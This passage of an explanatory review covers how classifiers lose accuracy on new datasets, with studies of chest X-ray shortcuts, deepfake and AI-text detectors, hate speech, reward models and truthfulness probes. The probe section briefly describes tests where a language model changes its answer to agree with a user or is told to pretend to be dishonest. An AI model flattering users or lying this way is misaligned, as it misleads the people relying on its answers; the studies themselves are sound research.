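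It's unclear how far this applies to emotion recognition. Wagner and colleagues found that fine-tuning the transformer layers worked better than training only the final layers for every network, but they compared the two on MSP-Podcast, the corpus they had trained on. Networks with fixed transformer layers might still have transferred better to IEMOCAP.

Feature distortion also can't fully explain Audio Flamingo 3's results. Its audio encoder stayed fixed, so any damage must have occurred in the language part. Fine-tuning on MELD and MSP-Podcast lowered the model's scores on those same corpora, which suggests that the training itself went badly. Zhang and colleagues used the same settings for both models and acknowledge that these may not have suited Audio Flamingo 3.

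Training very few parameters can therefore still do harm. In *HyPASE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) restrict the changes further. Their method mostly rescales existing weights in the audio encoder of Qwen2-Audio and adds small trainable modules, which together amount to about 0.12% of the model's parameters. They report good results on datasets not used in training.

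## Do the same failures appear in vision, medicine and other recorded signals?

The same failures appear in all of these fields, but the losses vary widely. Networks that read chest X-rays learn to recognise which hospital an image came from, and detectors of synthetic speech can do no better than chance on clips from the internet. For photographs of everyday objects, accuracy drops by a moderate and fairly predictable amount when a second team collects new images by the same procedure.

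### Pneumonia and the hospital as a shortcut

In *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks to detect pneumonia, using X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital or both. They then tested the networks at these hospitals and at a third hospital system, in Indiana. The table shows the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a network ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it. Guessing scores 0.5. Scores at hospitals used in training are in bold.

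| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | **0.750** | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | **0.802** | 0.756 |
| Both | **0.733** | **0.805** | 0.815 |

The pooled network scored 0.931 when the test mixed patients from NIH and Mount Sinai, far above its score at either hospital alone. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with 1% at NIH, so ranking patients only by hospital would score 0.861.

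Zech and colleagues emphasise the fall from 0.931 to 0.815 in Indiana, but much of that fall comes from the first figure being inflated. The pooled network did better in Indiana than either single-hospital network, so pooling may have helped. However, Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, and the 95% confidence interval for the 0.815 figure runs from 0.745 to 0.885.

A second experiment isolated the effect of the disease rates. Each training set contained 10,000 patients from each hospital and had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, but the share of cases from each hospital varied.

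| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate, NIH | AUC, same mix of hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

In the first and last rows, ranking by hospital alone would score 0.76, slightly more than the balanced network achieved by reading the images.

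Training on data from a single hospital doesn't remove the problem. A network could distinguish images from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from those taken in its emergency department without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41% against 33%). Zech and colleagues later found that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, one of which stored images with the colours inverted.

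### When every positive image comes from a different source

Early COVID-19 detectors had an even stronger shortcut. Many developers took positive X-rays from one collection and negative X-rays from another, so any difference between the collections predicted the diagnosis perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, reproduced this setup with 408 positive images, mostly from scientific publications, and 112,120 negative images from the NIH. On X-rays from Spain, the networks lost half their predictive performance.

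The networks relied partly on the markers that technicians place in X-rays to show left and right. When DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image, the predicted odds of COVID-19 for the negative image rose about a million-fold. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect.

When the source of each image and its diagnosis coincide, methods that hide the source can't help, because removing all information about the source also removes all information about the disease. Removing a narrower cue can work when the training data allow it. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) used adversarial training to remove information about whether the X-ray beam entered from the front or the back, which improved pneumonia detection at outside hospitals.

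DeGrave and colleagues also tested whether concept shift explained the loss in performance. Images chosen for publication probably show visible signs of disease, while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, which can be positive when the lungs look normal. The researchers relabelled the Spanish images, counting as positive only those in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. The loss in performance remained, so this difference in labelling was not its main cause.

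A network can rely on shortcuts and still do well at a new hospital. Networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the beam as accurately at new hospitals as at familiar ones. If either is related to the disease in both places, an external test will not reveal that a network uses it.

Better data collection can prevent some shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports differences in both sharpness and contrast between positive and negative images in COVIDx, a public collection assembled by computer scientists, but neither difference in three collections curated by medical professionals.

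### External tests of medical models since 2025

Recent studies show that a network can still rank patients well at a new hospital while its decisions become useless. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks on NIH X-rays and tested them on X-rays from Stanford and Hanoi. On the findings that NIH and Stanford share, the convolutional network's average AUC fell from 0.857 at NIH to 0.824 at Stanford. On the findings that NIH and Hanoi share, it rose from 0.829 at NIH to 0.893 in Hanoi. The rise is probably due to better test labels, because five radiologists agreed on the Hanoi labels, while software extracted the NIH labels from written reports.

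A network also needs a threshold to flag a finding, and thresholds chosen at NIH transferred badly. The convolutional network flagged 42% of patients with fluid in the lungs at NIH, but fewer than 1% at Stanford. It still ranked these patients well, with an AUC above 0.82, so a new threshold could recover much of the loss. Choosing one requires some labelled data from local patients. *From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation* (2026) cites an earlier Thai study by the same team in which local adaptation closed much of the gap.

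Chapagai and colleagues tested whether a heat map of the image regions behind a prediction can reveal mistakes, as developers often hope. They measured how much of these regions lay within the chest. Adding this measure to the network's confidence hardly improved error detection, and in Hanoi it made detection worse for the convolutional network. Confidence was a weak but more useful guide. In Hanoi, 57% of that network's flags were wrong, compared with 42% of the more confident half.

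A network can also fail on new data when it relies on the correct part of the image. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* (Moffett, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) tested a network that classifies the edge of a breast mass by comparing it with known examples. Its AUC was 0.95 on images from Duke University, where it was trained, but 0.63 on images from Emory University and 0.70 on a commercial collection. At all three sites, more than 90% of its strongest activation lay within the area marked as the mass, so a shortcut in the background is unlikely to explain the drop in AUC. One radiologist had labelled the edges for training, and radiologists at the other sites may have judged edges differently. The test sets were small, with 78 images from Duke and 103 from Emory.

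Two reviews show how much the losses vary:

- *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* covers six studies, all with lower scores on external data. In one, the share of healthy patients correctly cleared fell from 94% to 70% in an older group. In another, accuracy fell only from 92.3% to 91.1%.
- *Machine Learning for Parkinson’s Disease Biomarkers* lists two voice models whose AUC fell from 0.98 to 0.78 and from 0.89 to between 0.77 and 0.82. Several models of brain scans and brain activity lost almost nothing, and one reached 99.9% on external recordings. Such a score is encouraging but does not rule out a shortcut that both datasets share.

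### Photographs collected twice by the same procedure

In medicine, the patients, equipment and labels usually all change from one dataset to another. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) describes new test sets for two standard image benchmarks, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, built by following the original procedures so that as little as possible changed. Accuracy still fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10.

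Much of the ImageNet drop may come from how the researchers selected photographs for the new test set. They used annotators' agreement to match the difficulty of the original test set, but measured that agreement with only a few votes per image. Logan Engstrom and colleagues showed in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) that noise in these votes had made the new set harder than intended. Correcting for this left about 3.6 points of the average 11.7-point drop unexplained.

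The models kept almost exactly the same order on the new photographs, and each point gained on the old test set corresponded to more than one point on the new one. John Miller and colleagues found similar patterns across many models and several kinds of shift in *Accuracy on the Line* (2021). The relation is close to a straight line after a change of scale:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{target accuracy}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{source accuracy}) + b$$

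Here Φ⁻¹ converts an accuracy into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. If a = 1 and b = −0.4, a model with 80% accuracy on the source scores 67% on the target, and one with 95% scores 89%. The better model loses 6 points and the other loses 13, so the better model's lead grows from 15 points to 22.

Where this relation holds, developers can use held-out source accuracy to choose between models. They still need labelled target data to find a and b, and so work out how much accuracy a model will lose.

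### When the better model does worse elsewhere

The relation can fail when models differ in how much they rely on a shortcut. Zech and colleagues trained five networks with different disease rates, and the networks' ranking in Indiana was the exact reverse of their ranking at familiar hospitals. The researchers created this reversal deliberately, and each network had its own internal test set, but similar reversals can occur naturally.

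Miller and colleagues found only a weak relation for tumour detection on microscope slides from different hospitals. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-World Datasets* (2022), Damien Teney and colleagues later reported reversals on several real datasets. They argue that earlier studies could have missed reversals because the models they compared were too alike. If every model relies on the same shortcut to the same degree, comparing them cannot show how a model would perform without it.

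Heart sounds provide a recent example of a weak relation. In *Cross-Dataset Generalization in Phonocardiogram Murmur Classification*, Kutlu and Çolak (2026) trained networks to detect abnormal heart sounds, using recordings from children. They then tested the networks on two other collections: CinC, which contains mostly adults recorded with various devices, and Yaseen, which contains clear recordings made under one procedure. The table gives the AUC of two networks, and of one of them with domain-adversarial training added.

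| Network | Children (source) | CinC | Yaseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-BiLSTM | 0.903 | 0.727 | 0.806 |
| CNN-BiLSTM with adversarial training | – | 0.675 | 0.916 |
| PCG-MambaConformer | 0.862 | 0.601 | 0.985 |

The network with the lower source score did better on Yaseen and worse on CinC. When Kutlu and Çolak removed recordings with uncertain labels from the training data, the source AUC of PCG-MambaConformer rose to 0.948, but its AUC fell to 0.447 on CinC and 0.893 on Yaseen. Part of the source gain is artificial, because the removal also took the hardest cases out of the source test set, while the external test sets did not change.

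Adversarial training helped on Yaseen but did harm on CinC. Kutlu and Çolak suggest that alignment works better when the target recordings resemble one another, but their two targets also differ in patients, diseases and sound quality. Differences in class proportions can make alignment harmful, but they do not explain why only CinC got worse. About 25% of the source recordings are abnormal, compared with 21% in CinC and 80% in Yaseen, so alignment should have done more harm on Yaseen. Even if balanced sampling raised the source share to 50%, the mismatch would be about the same for both targets.

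The networks also failed in different ways on the two datasets. On Yaseen, choosing a new threshold with target labels raised one network's unweighted average recall (UAR) from 50% to 90%. On CinC, the best possible threshold raised UAR by an average of only 2 points across nine networks, so most of the loss there came from ranking the recordings badly.

### Detecting synthetic speech outside the laboratory

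Audio deepfake detectors distinguish real speech from computer-generated speech. Researchers usually report the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes the detector misses equals the share of real clips it wrongly flags. Lower is better, and guessing gives 50%.

*Does Audio Deepfake Detection Generalize?* (2022) took detectors trained on ASVspoof 2019, a standard benchmark, and tested them on real-world clips of public figures. Error rates rose by roughly 200% to 1,000%, and many detectors did no better than guessing. Adding the benchmark's test portion to the training data did not help the best detector, whose error stayed at about 33%. All parts of the benchmark draw on the same collection of voices, so the extra data may have added little useful variety.

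Pretrained speech networks improve audio deepfake detection, as they do emotion recognition. In *A robust audio deepfake detection system via multi-view feature* (2024), every system that used hand-designed measurements had an error above 50% on the real-world clips, while one that used features from HuBERT had an error of 27.5%. Another kind of feature gave an error of 75.4%. Reversing all of that detector's answers would have cut its error to 24.6%, lower than HuBERT's, so it had learned something useful about the clips but applied it in reverse.

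*Harder or Different?* (2024) separates two possible reasons why fake-audio detectors perform worse on a new dataset. The new clips may be harder to classify, or the cues for recognising fakes may differ from those in the training data. The difference in cues accounted for almost all of the loss in performance on real-world clips. Both causes contributed to the loss when fakes had been altered by telephone and compression systems.

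More training data helps only some of the time. *Generalizable Detection of Audio Deepfakes* (2025) reports that adding the ASVspoof5 benchmark to the training data improved results on some test sets and worsened them on others, including ASVspoof5 itself. The best system learned from the outputs of a separate detector trained on ASVspoof5 and left the ASVspoof5 recordings out of its own training set.

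Speech generators keep improving, which makes deepfake detection harder in a way that has no equivalent in emotion recognition. *Why Speech Deepfake Detectors Won't Generalize* (2025) argues that any detector trained on a fixed collection will therefore perform worse over the years. Some fakes may also become impossible to distinguish from real speech, especially after compression.

### Emotion in brain recordings

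Researchers can use datasets of brain activity to test emotion recognition with less variation in equipment. In *Unsupervised Pairwise Learning Optimization Framework for Cross-Corpus EEG-Based Emotion Recognition*, Li, Wu and Liang (2025) used three corpora recorded with the same 62-channel system while people watched films chosen to provoke emotions. They kept three classes (negative, neutral and positive), so guessing would be right about 33% of the time.

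Cross-corpus accuracy was still low. Domain-adversarial training averaged 39.9% over the six pairs of corpora, while a small network without adaptation averaged 40.0%. The best new method, McdPL, reached 58.9%. It also uses adversarial training, but adds two classifiers trained to give different predictions for uncertain target recordings, then adjusts the features to bring those recordings closer to the source. Removing the domain classifier from McdPL lowered accuracy by 9 points on the pair tested, so adversarial training can help as part of a larger method even when it has little effect alone.

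These results depend partly on having unlabelled recordings from the test subjects. In a version that used all recording sessions, McdPL averaged 58.9% when it could adapt to those recordings and 51.7% on people left out of the adaptation, which is the situation a system for new users would face.

### Do adaptation methods beat plain training?

The broadest comparison is *WILDS* (2021), for which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues assembled ten datasets with shifts that occur in practice rather than ones created for a test. These include photographs from wildlife cameras in new locations and tumour slides from new hospitals. A network trained on slides from three hospitals correctly classified about 93% of other slides from those hospitals, but only about 70% of slides from a new one. Methods designed to use the differences between training sources, including correlation alignment and invariant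 risk minimisation, generally did no better than plain training.

Those methods had no data from the target, so Shiori Sagawa and colleagues added unlabelled data to eight of the datasets in *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (2022). They compared domain-adversarial training, methods that learn from their own predictions, and self-supervised pretraining. These had limited success, and none consistently beat plain training, which agrees with the results from DomainBed.

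Pretraining on much broader data has made a larger difference for photographs. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), Alec Radford and colleagues introduced CLIP, a network trained to match 400 million images from the internet with their captions. It can classify a photograph by comparing it with the names of the possible classes. CLIP scored 76.2% on the original ImageNet test set without training on ImageNet's labels, equalling a conventional network trained on them. On the new ImageNet test set, CLIP scored 70.1% and the conventional network scored 64.3%. On sketches of the same kinds of objects, CLIP scored 60.2% and the conventional network scored 25.2%.

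CLIP therefore lies well above the line that earlier models follow. Its training images probably included many sketches, so its advantage may come more from having seen similar images in training than from an ability to handle unfamiliar ones. When Radford and colleagues trained a classifier on CLIP's features with ImageNet labels, accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9 points, but average accuracy on the shifted datasets fell slightly.

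### What is different about emotional speech

Networks learned shortcuts even from the NIH collection of X-rays, which is much larger than emotion corpora. A large collection can also contain few positive cases, as with the COVID-19 images.

The fields differ more in how far people agree on the labels. A clip of speech is either synthetic or real, whatever listeners think, so deepfake detectors can fail badly even when annotators don't disagree. Medical labels are less certain. Zech and colleagues counted a Mount Sinai patient as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser rule than at the other hospitals. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025) includes a report that labelling software marked as pneumonia, although it described no sign of the disease. Two radiologists who checked samples from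 two large collections often disagreed with the public labels.

Researchers can compare X-ray labels with a laboratory test or a panel's judgement. But for emotion labels, the speaker's intention and the listeners' perception are both reasonable standards, and they often differ.

None of these studies measures exactly how much of the performance loss comes from concept shift. The relabelled COVID-19 images suggest that one difference in labelling contributed little, and for deepfakes there is no labelling rule for annotators to disagree about. Concept shift probably accounts for a larger share of the loss in emotional speech, particularly between acted and natural corpora.

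## Do they appear in language models and the classifiers built on them?

They do, mostly in classifiers trained on narrow data. A large language model is trained on so much text that few topics are new to it, and a prompt can specify how to define a label. But a classifier built on one is often trained on a single dataset and can fail on another. Reward models, which score a language model's answers, scored about 8 percentage points lower on average when tested on a different dataset of helpful answers. Detectors of AI-written text can do no better than chance on a new kind of writing.

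### Sentiment in product reviews

Classifying product reviews as positive or negative was an early test case for text. In *Biographies, Bollywood, Boom-boxes and Blenders* (2007), Blitzer, Dredze and Pereira trained classifiers on reviews of one type of product and adapted them to another. Reviewers may call a book "well-written" and a kitchen appliance "a breeze to use", so a classifier trained on book reviews doesn't learn that "a breeze to use" is praise.

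Their method, structural correspondence learning, starts from words such as "good" and "terrible", which express the same opinion about any product. Using unlabelled reviews of both types, it learns to predict these words from the rest of the review. "Well-written" and "a breeze to use" both tend to appear with "good", so the method gives them similar features. The classifier can then apply what it learned about one phrase to the other.

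Blitzer and colleagues' adaptation method removed 46% of the extra error that sentiment classifiers make when applied to a different type of product. For example, if a classifier trained on the target product were wrong on 15% of reviews and an unadapted one on 25%, the method would reduce the 25% to about 20%. Sentiment is a favourable case for adaptation because "positive" means much the same for every product.

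### When datasets define hate speech differently

What counts as hate speech varies between datasets. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection*, a 2021 review, reports that posts labelled "hate speech" in one Twitter dataset differ greatly from posts with the same label in another. Emotion labels also vary between corpora when annotators follow different rules.

*Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection* (2026) combines sixteen datasets in four languages by reducing their labels to "hate" and "neutral". Some of the datasets distinguish hateful posts from merely offensive ones, and the paper counts both as hate. Among its English datasets, the share of hateful posts ranges from 12% to 59%. The highest share belongs to HateXplain, whose labels were merged this way, so part of the apparent label shift comes from the definition of hate. *How Hate Speech Varies by Target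 Identity* (2022) resamples its data to 30% hateful posts, which removes differences in class proportions but not differences in how the datasets define hate.

*On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse* (2020) describes a classifier trained on Wikipedia comments with toxicity labels and tested on tweets. The classifier recognised 94% of abusive tweets in one collection, but the paper concludes that the Wikipedia data are poorly suited to detecting sexist or racist tweets. Among tweets on an explicitly offensive topic, it correctly classified all the abusive ones but only 26% of those that annotators considered normal. It seems to react to offensive words even where annotators saw no abuse. However, only 0.1% of the normal tweets are on that topic, so this error explains little of the overall result.

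Most studies do less to identify the cause. *Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection* (2025) points out that researchers usually test on another dataset without a clear measure of how it differs from the first. *xList-Hate* (2026) attributes poor transfer both to differing definitions and to shortcuts in the datasets. A drop in accuracy alone can't show how much each contributes.

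Transfer has partly succeeded in recent work. *PersonaHate* (2026) trains detectors on synthetic posts generated with a range of personas, and the best ones have an F1 score above 70% on three of four benchmarks with different labelling schemes. One detector scored 89.8% on HateBenchSet and 70.9% on HateXplain. The second figure may mean little, because a detector that called every HateXplain post hateful would score 74% if F1 covers only the hateful class and offensive posts count as hateful.

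### Detecting AI-written text

As with synthetic speech, the labels for AI-written text don't depend on annotators' judgement. Detectors can still fail on text from a new generator or on a new kind of writing, and a good experiment changes one of these at a time.

*Detecting the Machine* (2026) takes detectors trained on HC3, a dataset of answers by people and by ChatGPT, and tests them on texts from five other language models. When the new models' answers came from the HC3 domain, one detector's area under the curve (AUC) was between 0.976 and 0.993. On a different collection, ELI5, another detector scored between 0.499 and 0.607, where guessing scores 0.5. It did badly whichever model had written the text, so the change of domain is the likely cause. The test doesn't show which property of the texts mattered. The two ranges also belong to different detectors, so comparing them doesn't show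 how much the change of domain lowered performance.

Detectors of AI-written text can also fail on text from a new generator. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) compares detectors trained on two corpora by testing them on text from generators absent from both. One detector missed 23.3% of texts by GPT-5.2 but only 0.8% of those by DeepSeek V3.2. The other missed about 3.5% of each. The paper concludes that the detectors rely on patterns specific to their training data, but this is an inference from the uneven results. The test also contained no human writing, so a detector that labelled every text AI-written would have had a miss rate of zero.

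*SnapJudge* (2026) comes closer to testing a particular shortcut. It compares two detectors for mathematical writing. One reads LaTeX source code, and the other, SnapJudge, reads the compiled page. On unseen generators, the source-code detector lost 11.0 points on proofs and 6.9 on prose, while SnapJudge lost 6.8 and 4.1. LaTeX has more than one way to mark a formula within a sentence, and language models differ in which they use, but the compiled pages look the same. The paper conjectures that the source-code detector relies partly on such markup.

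The comparison supports this conjecture but doesn't prove it, because reading a page differs from reading source code in many other ways. Researchers could test it by rewriting all the formulas in the same markup and retraining the first detector. Even if the conjecture is right, SnapJudge's own losses must have another cause.

### What changes after pretraining on public text

Much of the slang on Twitter is missing from Wikipedia comments, so a classifier trained from scratch on those comments can't learn it, but a pretrained language model's training data probably includes it. Pretraining therefore reduces the part of covariate shift that reweighting can't correct, where the target contains inputs unlike any in the source. A classifier built on the model can still learn a shortcut from its own, much smaller training set.

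Outsiders usually can't check whether a given text was in the pretraining data, because developers rarely disclose them. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, used perplexity as a substitute. For a text of N tokens (words or parts of words) u₁ to u_N, it is

$$\exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(u_i \mid u_1,\dots,u_{i-1})\Big)$$

A perplexity of 20 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. For OLMo, a family of models with public training data, perplexity correlated closely with how often a statement's word sequences occurred in that data.

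Haller and colleagues then made true and false statements less familiar by adding typos, changing the word order or translating them. For each version, they trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to tell true statements from false ones. With one Llama model, the AUC was at least 0.96 on simple statements in their original form, but it fell as perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts the text, rose. The researchers trained and tested each probe on the same kind of altered text, so the fall doesn't come from moving a probe to a new dataset.

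Haller and colleagues conclude that the model's knowledge depends on how closely a statement resembles the training text. But typos also make a statement harder to understand, and machine translation adds errors, so unfamiliarity isn't the only possible cause.

Prompts can help with concept shift by defining the label. For example, a developer could write that an insult counts as hate speech only if it attacks someone as a member of a group. The developer has to know which definition to use, however, and *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) notes that very few computer science papers on hate speech state theirs.

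Models also don't always apply a stated preference correctly. *RMGAP* (2026) tests reward models with prompts that indicate the style of answer the user wants. One prompt about armed robbery asks for a precise legal definition, while another asks for an explanation for teenagers at a community workshop. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork model ranked 70% of answer pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

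The effects on the three kinds of shift therefore differ:

| Kind of shift | What pretraining and prompts can reduce | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Unfamiliar topics and vocabulary | Unusual wording, and narrow data for classifiers built on the model |
| Label shift | Little, unless the developer knows the new class proportions | Errors from assuming the wrong proportions |
| Concept shift | Differences that a written definition covers | Unpublished definitions and annotators' unwritten habits |

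### Reward models on unfamiliar data

Developers use reward models to train language models to give answers that people prefer. A reward model gives each answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). It learns from pairs in which a person or another model has preferred one answer, y⁺, to the other, y⁻. Training raises the probability that the model assigns to the recorded preference:

$$P(y^+ \text{ preferred to } y^-) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-))}}$$

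Accuracy is the share of new pairs in which the preferred answer gets the higher score, so guessing gives 50%.

Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, tested how well reward models transfer between datasets of helpful answers. These are the accuracies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on each dataset's own labels, in per cent:

| Trained on | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
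|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | **79.3** | 61.0 | 73.5 |
| Anthropic Helpful | 67.8 | **72.6** | 71.5 |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3 | 64.7 | **77.3** |

The model trained on HelpSteer3 scores 79.3% on HelpSteer3 but 61.0% on Anthropic Helpful. About 7 of those 18 points reflect a harder test, because a model trained on Anthropic Helpful scores only 72.6% on it. Across the six transfers in the table, the transferred models score an average of 8.2 points lower than models trained on the target dataset, a loss of 31% of the accuracy above chance.

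Transfer worked much better between the harmlessness datasets. The average loss was 5.2 points across both kinds of data and two model families, and 8.4 points for the helpfulness datasets, so the harmlessness datasets must have averaged about 2.

Le and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the causes, because the datasets differ in their prompts, answers and labels. The labels come from people in HelpSteer3 and from GPT-4 in UltraFeedback. A shortcut of favouring long answers is an unlikely explanation, because the preferred answer is the longer one in 56% to 59% of pairs in all three of their helpfulness datasets, so the shortcut would work about equally well in each.

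They also tested whether fine-tuning damages useful pretrained features, as Ananya Kumar and colleagues had found with images. They trained reward models on a smaller model's labels and added a penalty for moving the internal features away from their pretrained values. The penalty reduced the average gap to a model trained on the target dataset's own labels from 6.4 to 5.5 points. But it improved accuracy on the source dataset by about as much, 1.1 points, so the result is weak evidence that damaged features cause the loss in transfer.

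Accuracy on the source dataset can also be a poor guide to which reward model will transfer. A Qwen model trained on HelpSteer3's own labels scored 79.2% on HelpSteer3 and 58.4% on Anthropic Helpful. Another, trained on labels that a smaller model had chosen with the help of written reasons based on general principles, scored 64.2% on HelpSteer3 and 67.6% on Anthropic Helpful. This reversal departs from the nearly linear relation between source and target accuracy found for many image classifiers.

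Reward models that also take images can lose more accuracy on new datasets. In *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025), accuracy averaged 91.4% on the training dataset and 68.1% on others. A model trained on the POVID dataset scored 100% on it but as low as 47.8% on other datasets. The paper attributes the drop to shortcuts that use only one kind of input, such as judging an answer by its text without using the image.

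### A cause that researchers tested directly

Changing only the wording of the answers can show whether a reward model depends on it. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, did this with two types of reward model. An explicit one adds a final layer that turns the language model's features for the whole answer into a score. An implicit one has no extra layer, and its score depends on how much training has raised the answer's probability:

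$$r(x,y) = \beta \,\ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here π is the probability after training, π_ref the probability before it, and β a constant.

Suppose the one-word answer "Yes" is preferred to "No" in the training data, and the test compares "Sure" with "Nope". If the internal features stay fixed, an explicit model can rank "Sure" higher because its features resemble those of "Yes". Razin and colleagues proved that, with fixed features and one-token training answers, an implicit model can do no better than guess between two answers that weren't in its training data, because training changes both scores by the same amount.

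One test used answers that agree or disagree with a statement. Explicit and implicit models both ranked the original answers perfectly. On paraphrased answers, the explicit models still scored 100%, but the implicit ones scored 2%. That is far below chance because raising the probability of one way of agreeing can lower the probability of others.

The results were less extreme for six language models trained on UltraFeedback. The table shows average accuracy in per cent:

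| Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback, with answers paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |

Razin and colleagues also tested a rival explanation, that implicit models do worse because they must learn to produce good answers as well as recognise them. On a task of finding routes through a network, implicit models recognised correct answers 99.3% of the time without producing any.

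The proof and the controlled tests are strong evidence that implicit models do worse on paraphrases because they rely on exact wording. They don't explain why implicit models did better on mathematics and code, or why explicit models lost 9 points when the wording changed. Paraphrasing may have removed some of the faults that made one answer worse, in which case the original preference would no longer be right.

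Unfamiliar prompts may matter less than unfamiliar answers. The 2025 survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* cites an experiment in which accuracy fell from 72.3% to 70.3% when researchers translated the prompts, and to 65.7% when they replaced some words in the answers with random ones. The two changes aren't equally severe, though, because random words also damage an answer's meaning.

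### Do truthfulness probes work on other datasets?

A probe trained to recognise when a language model's answer is wrong would be most useful on questions without known answers, so it needs to work beyond its training data. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven question datasets. Each probe used a weighted sum of a model's internal features to predict whether the model's answer was correct. Probes transferred well between three datasets of factual questions but poorly between most other pairs, such as biology and arithmetic.

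Training on the six other datasets together didn't solve the problem. When the training data also included the target dataset, the probes did almost as well as those trained on the target alone. Milner and colleagues found much the same with emotion corpora.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) found more transfer. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, probes trained on any one of five kinds of statement (definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts about fictional worlds, and ethics) worked well on the others. But these probes had an AUC of only about 0.55 when the model had changed its answer to agree with a user.

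The probes did no better on a test that told the model to pretend to be dishonest, where a true statement counted as a lie because it went against what the user had asked for. The test deliberately creates concept shift, since the same statement gets the opposite label. A probe trained on this test had an AUC of 0.28 on the ordinary statements, so reversing its answers would have raised the AUC to 0.72.

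A single probe trained on all the kinds of data together did well on each, so one rule can work for all of them. This doesn't show that training would find that rule without examples from the target. Ying and colleagues also cite earlier work in which training on more than 40 datasets gave good transfer to new tasks, so the six datasets in Azizian and colleagues' pools may have been too few.

Both teams explain failed transfer by comparing the probes' weights. Azizian and colleagues found a correlation of 0.59 between the similarity of two probes and how well one worked on the other's data. Ying and colleagues predicted transfer almost perfectly with a different measure. If w_A and w_B are the weights of two probes and Σ is the covariance of the features in the test data, it is

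$$\frac{w_A^{\top}\Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^{\top}\Sigma\, w_A}\;\sqrt{w_B^{\top}\Sigma\, w_B}}$$

This measure equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. A probe trained on the target data is nearly always right, so another probe with closely matching scores must also do well. The measure therefore describes the failure more than it explains it, and calculating it requires a probe trained with target labels.

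Comparing versions of the same model gives better evidence of a cause. When probes trained on four of the five kinds of statement were tested on answers changed to agree with a user, their AUC was 0.74 before the Llama model was trained further to be a chat assistant and 0.62 afterwards. That training probably made transfer harder, but transfer was already weak. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) instead varies the difficulty of statements within one subject, and finds that transfer gets much worse when the statements take only a few more steps to evaluate.

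Developers can make a probe more cautious, but it then recognises far fewer correct answers on new tasks. Azizian and colleagues wanted probes to accept no more than 30% of wrong answers. On tasks left out of training, ordinary probes accepted 34% on average, and at least 69% in the worst fifth of cases. The most cautious method lowered the average to 9%, but it recognised only 24% of correct answers, compared with 52% for the ordinary probes.
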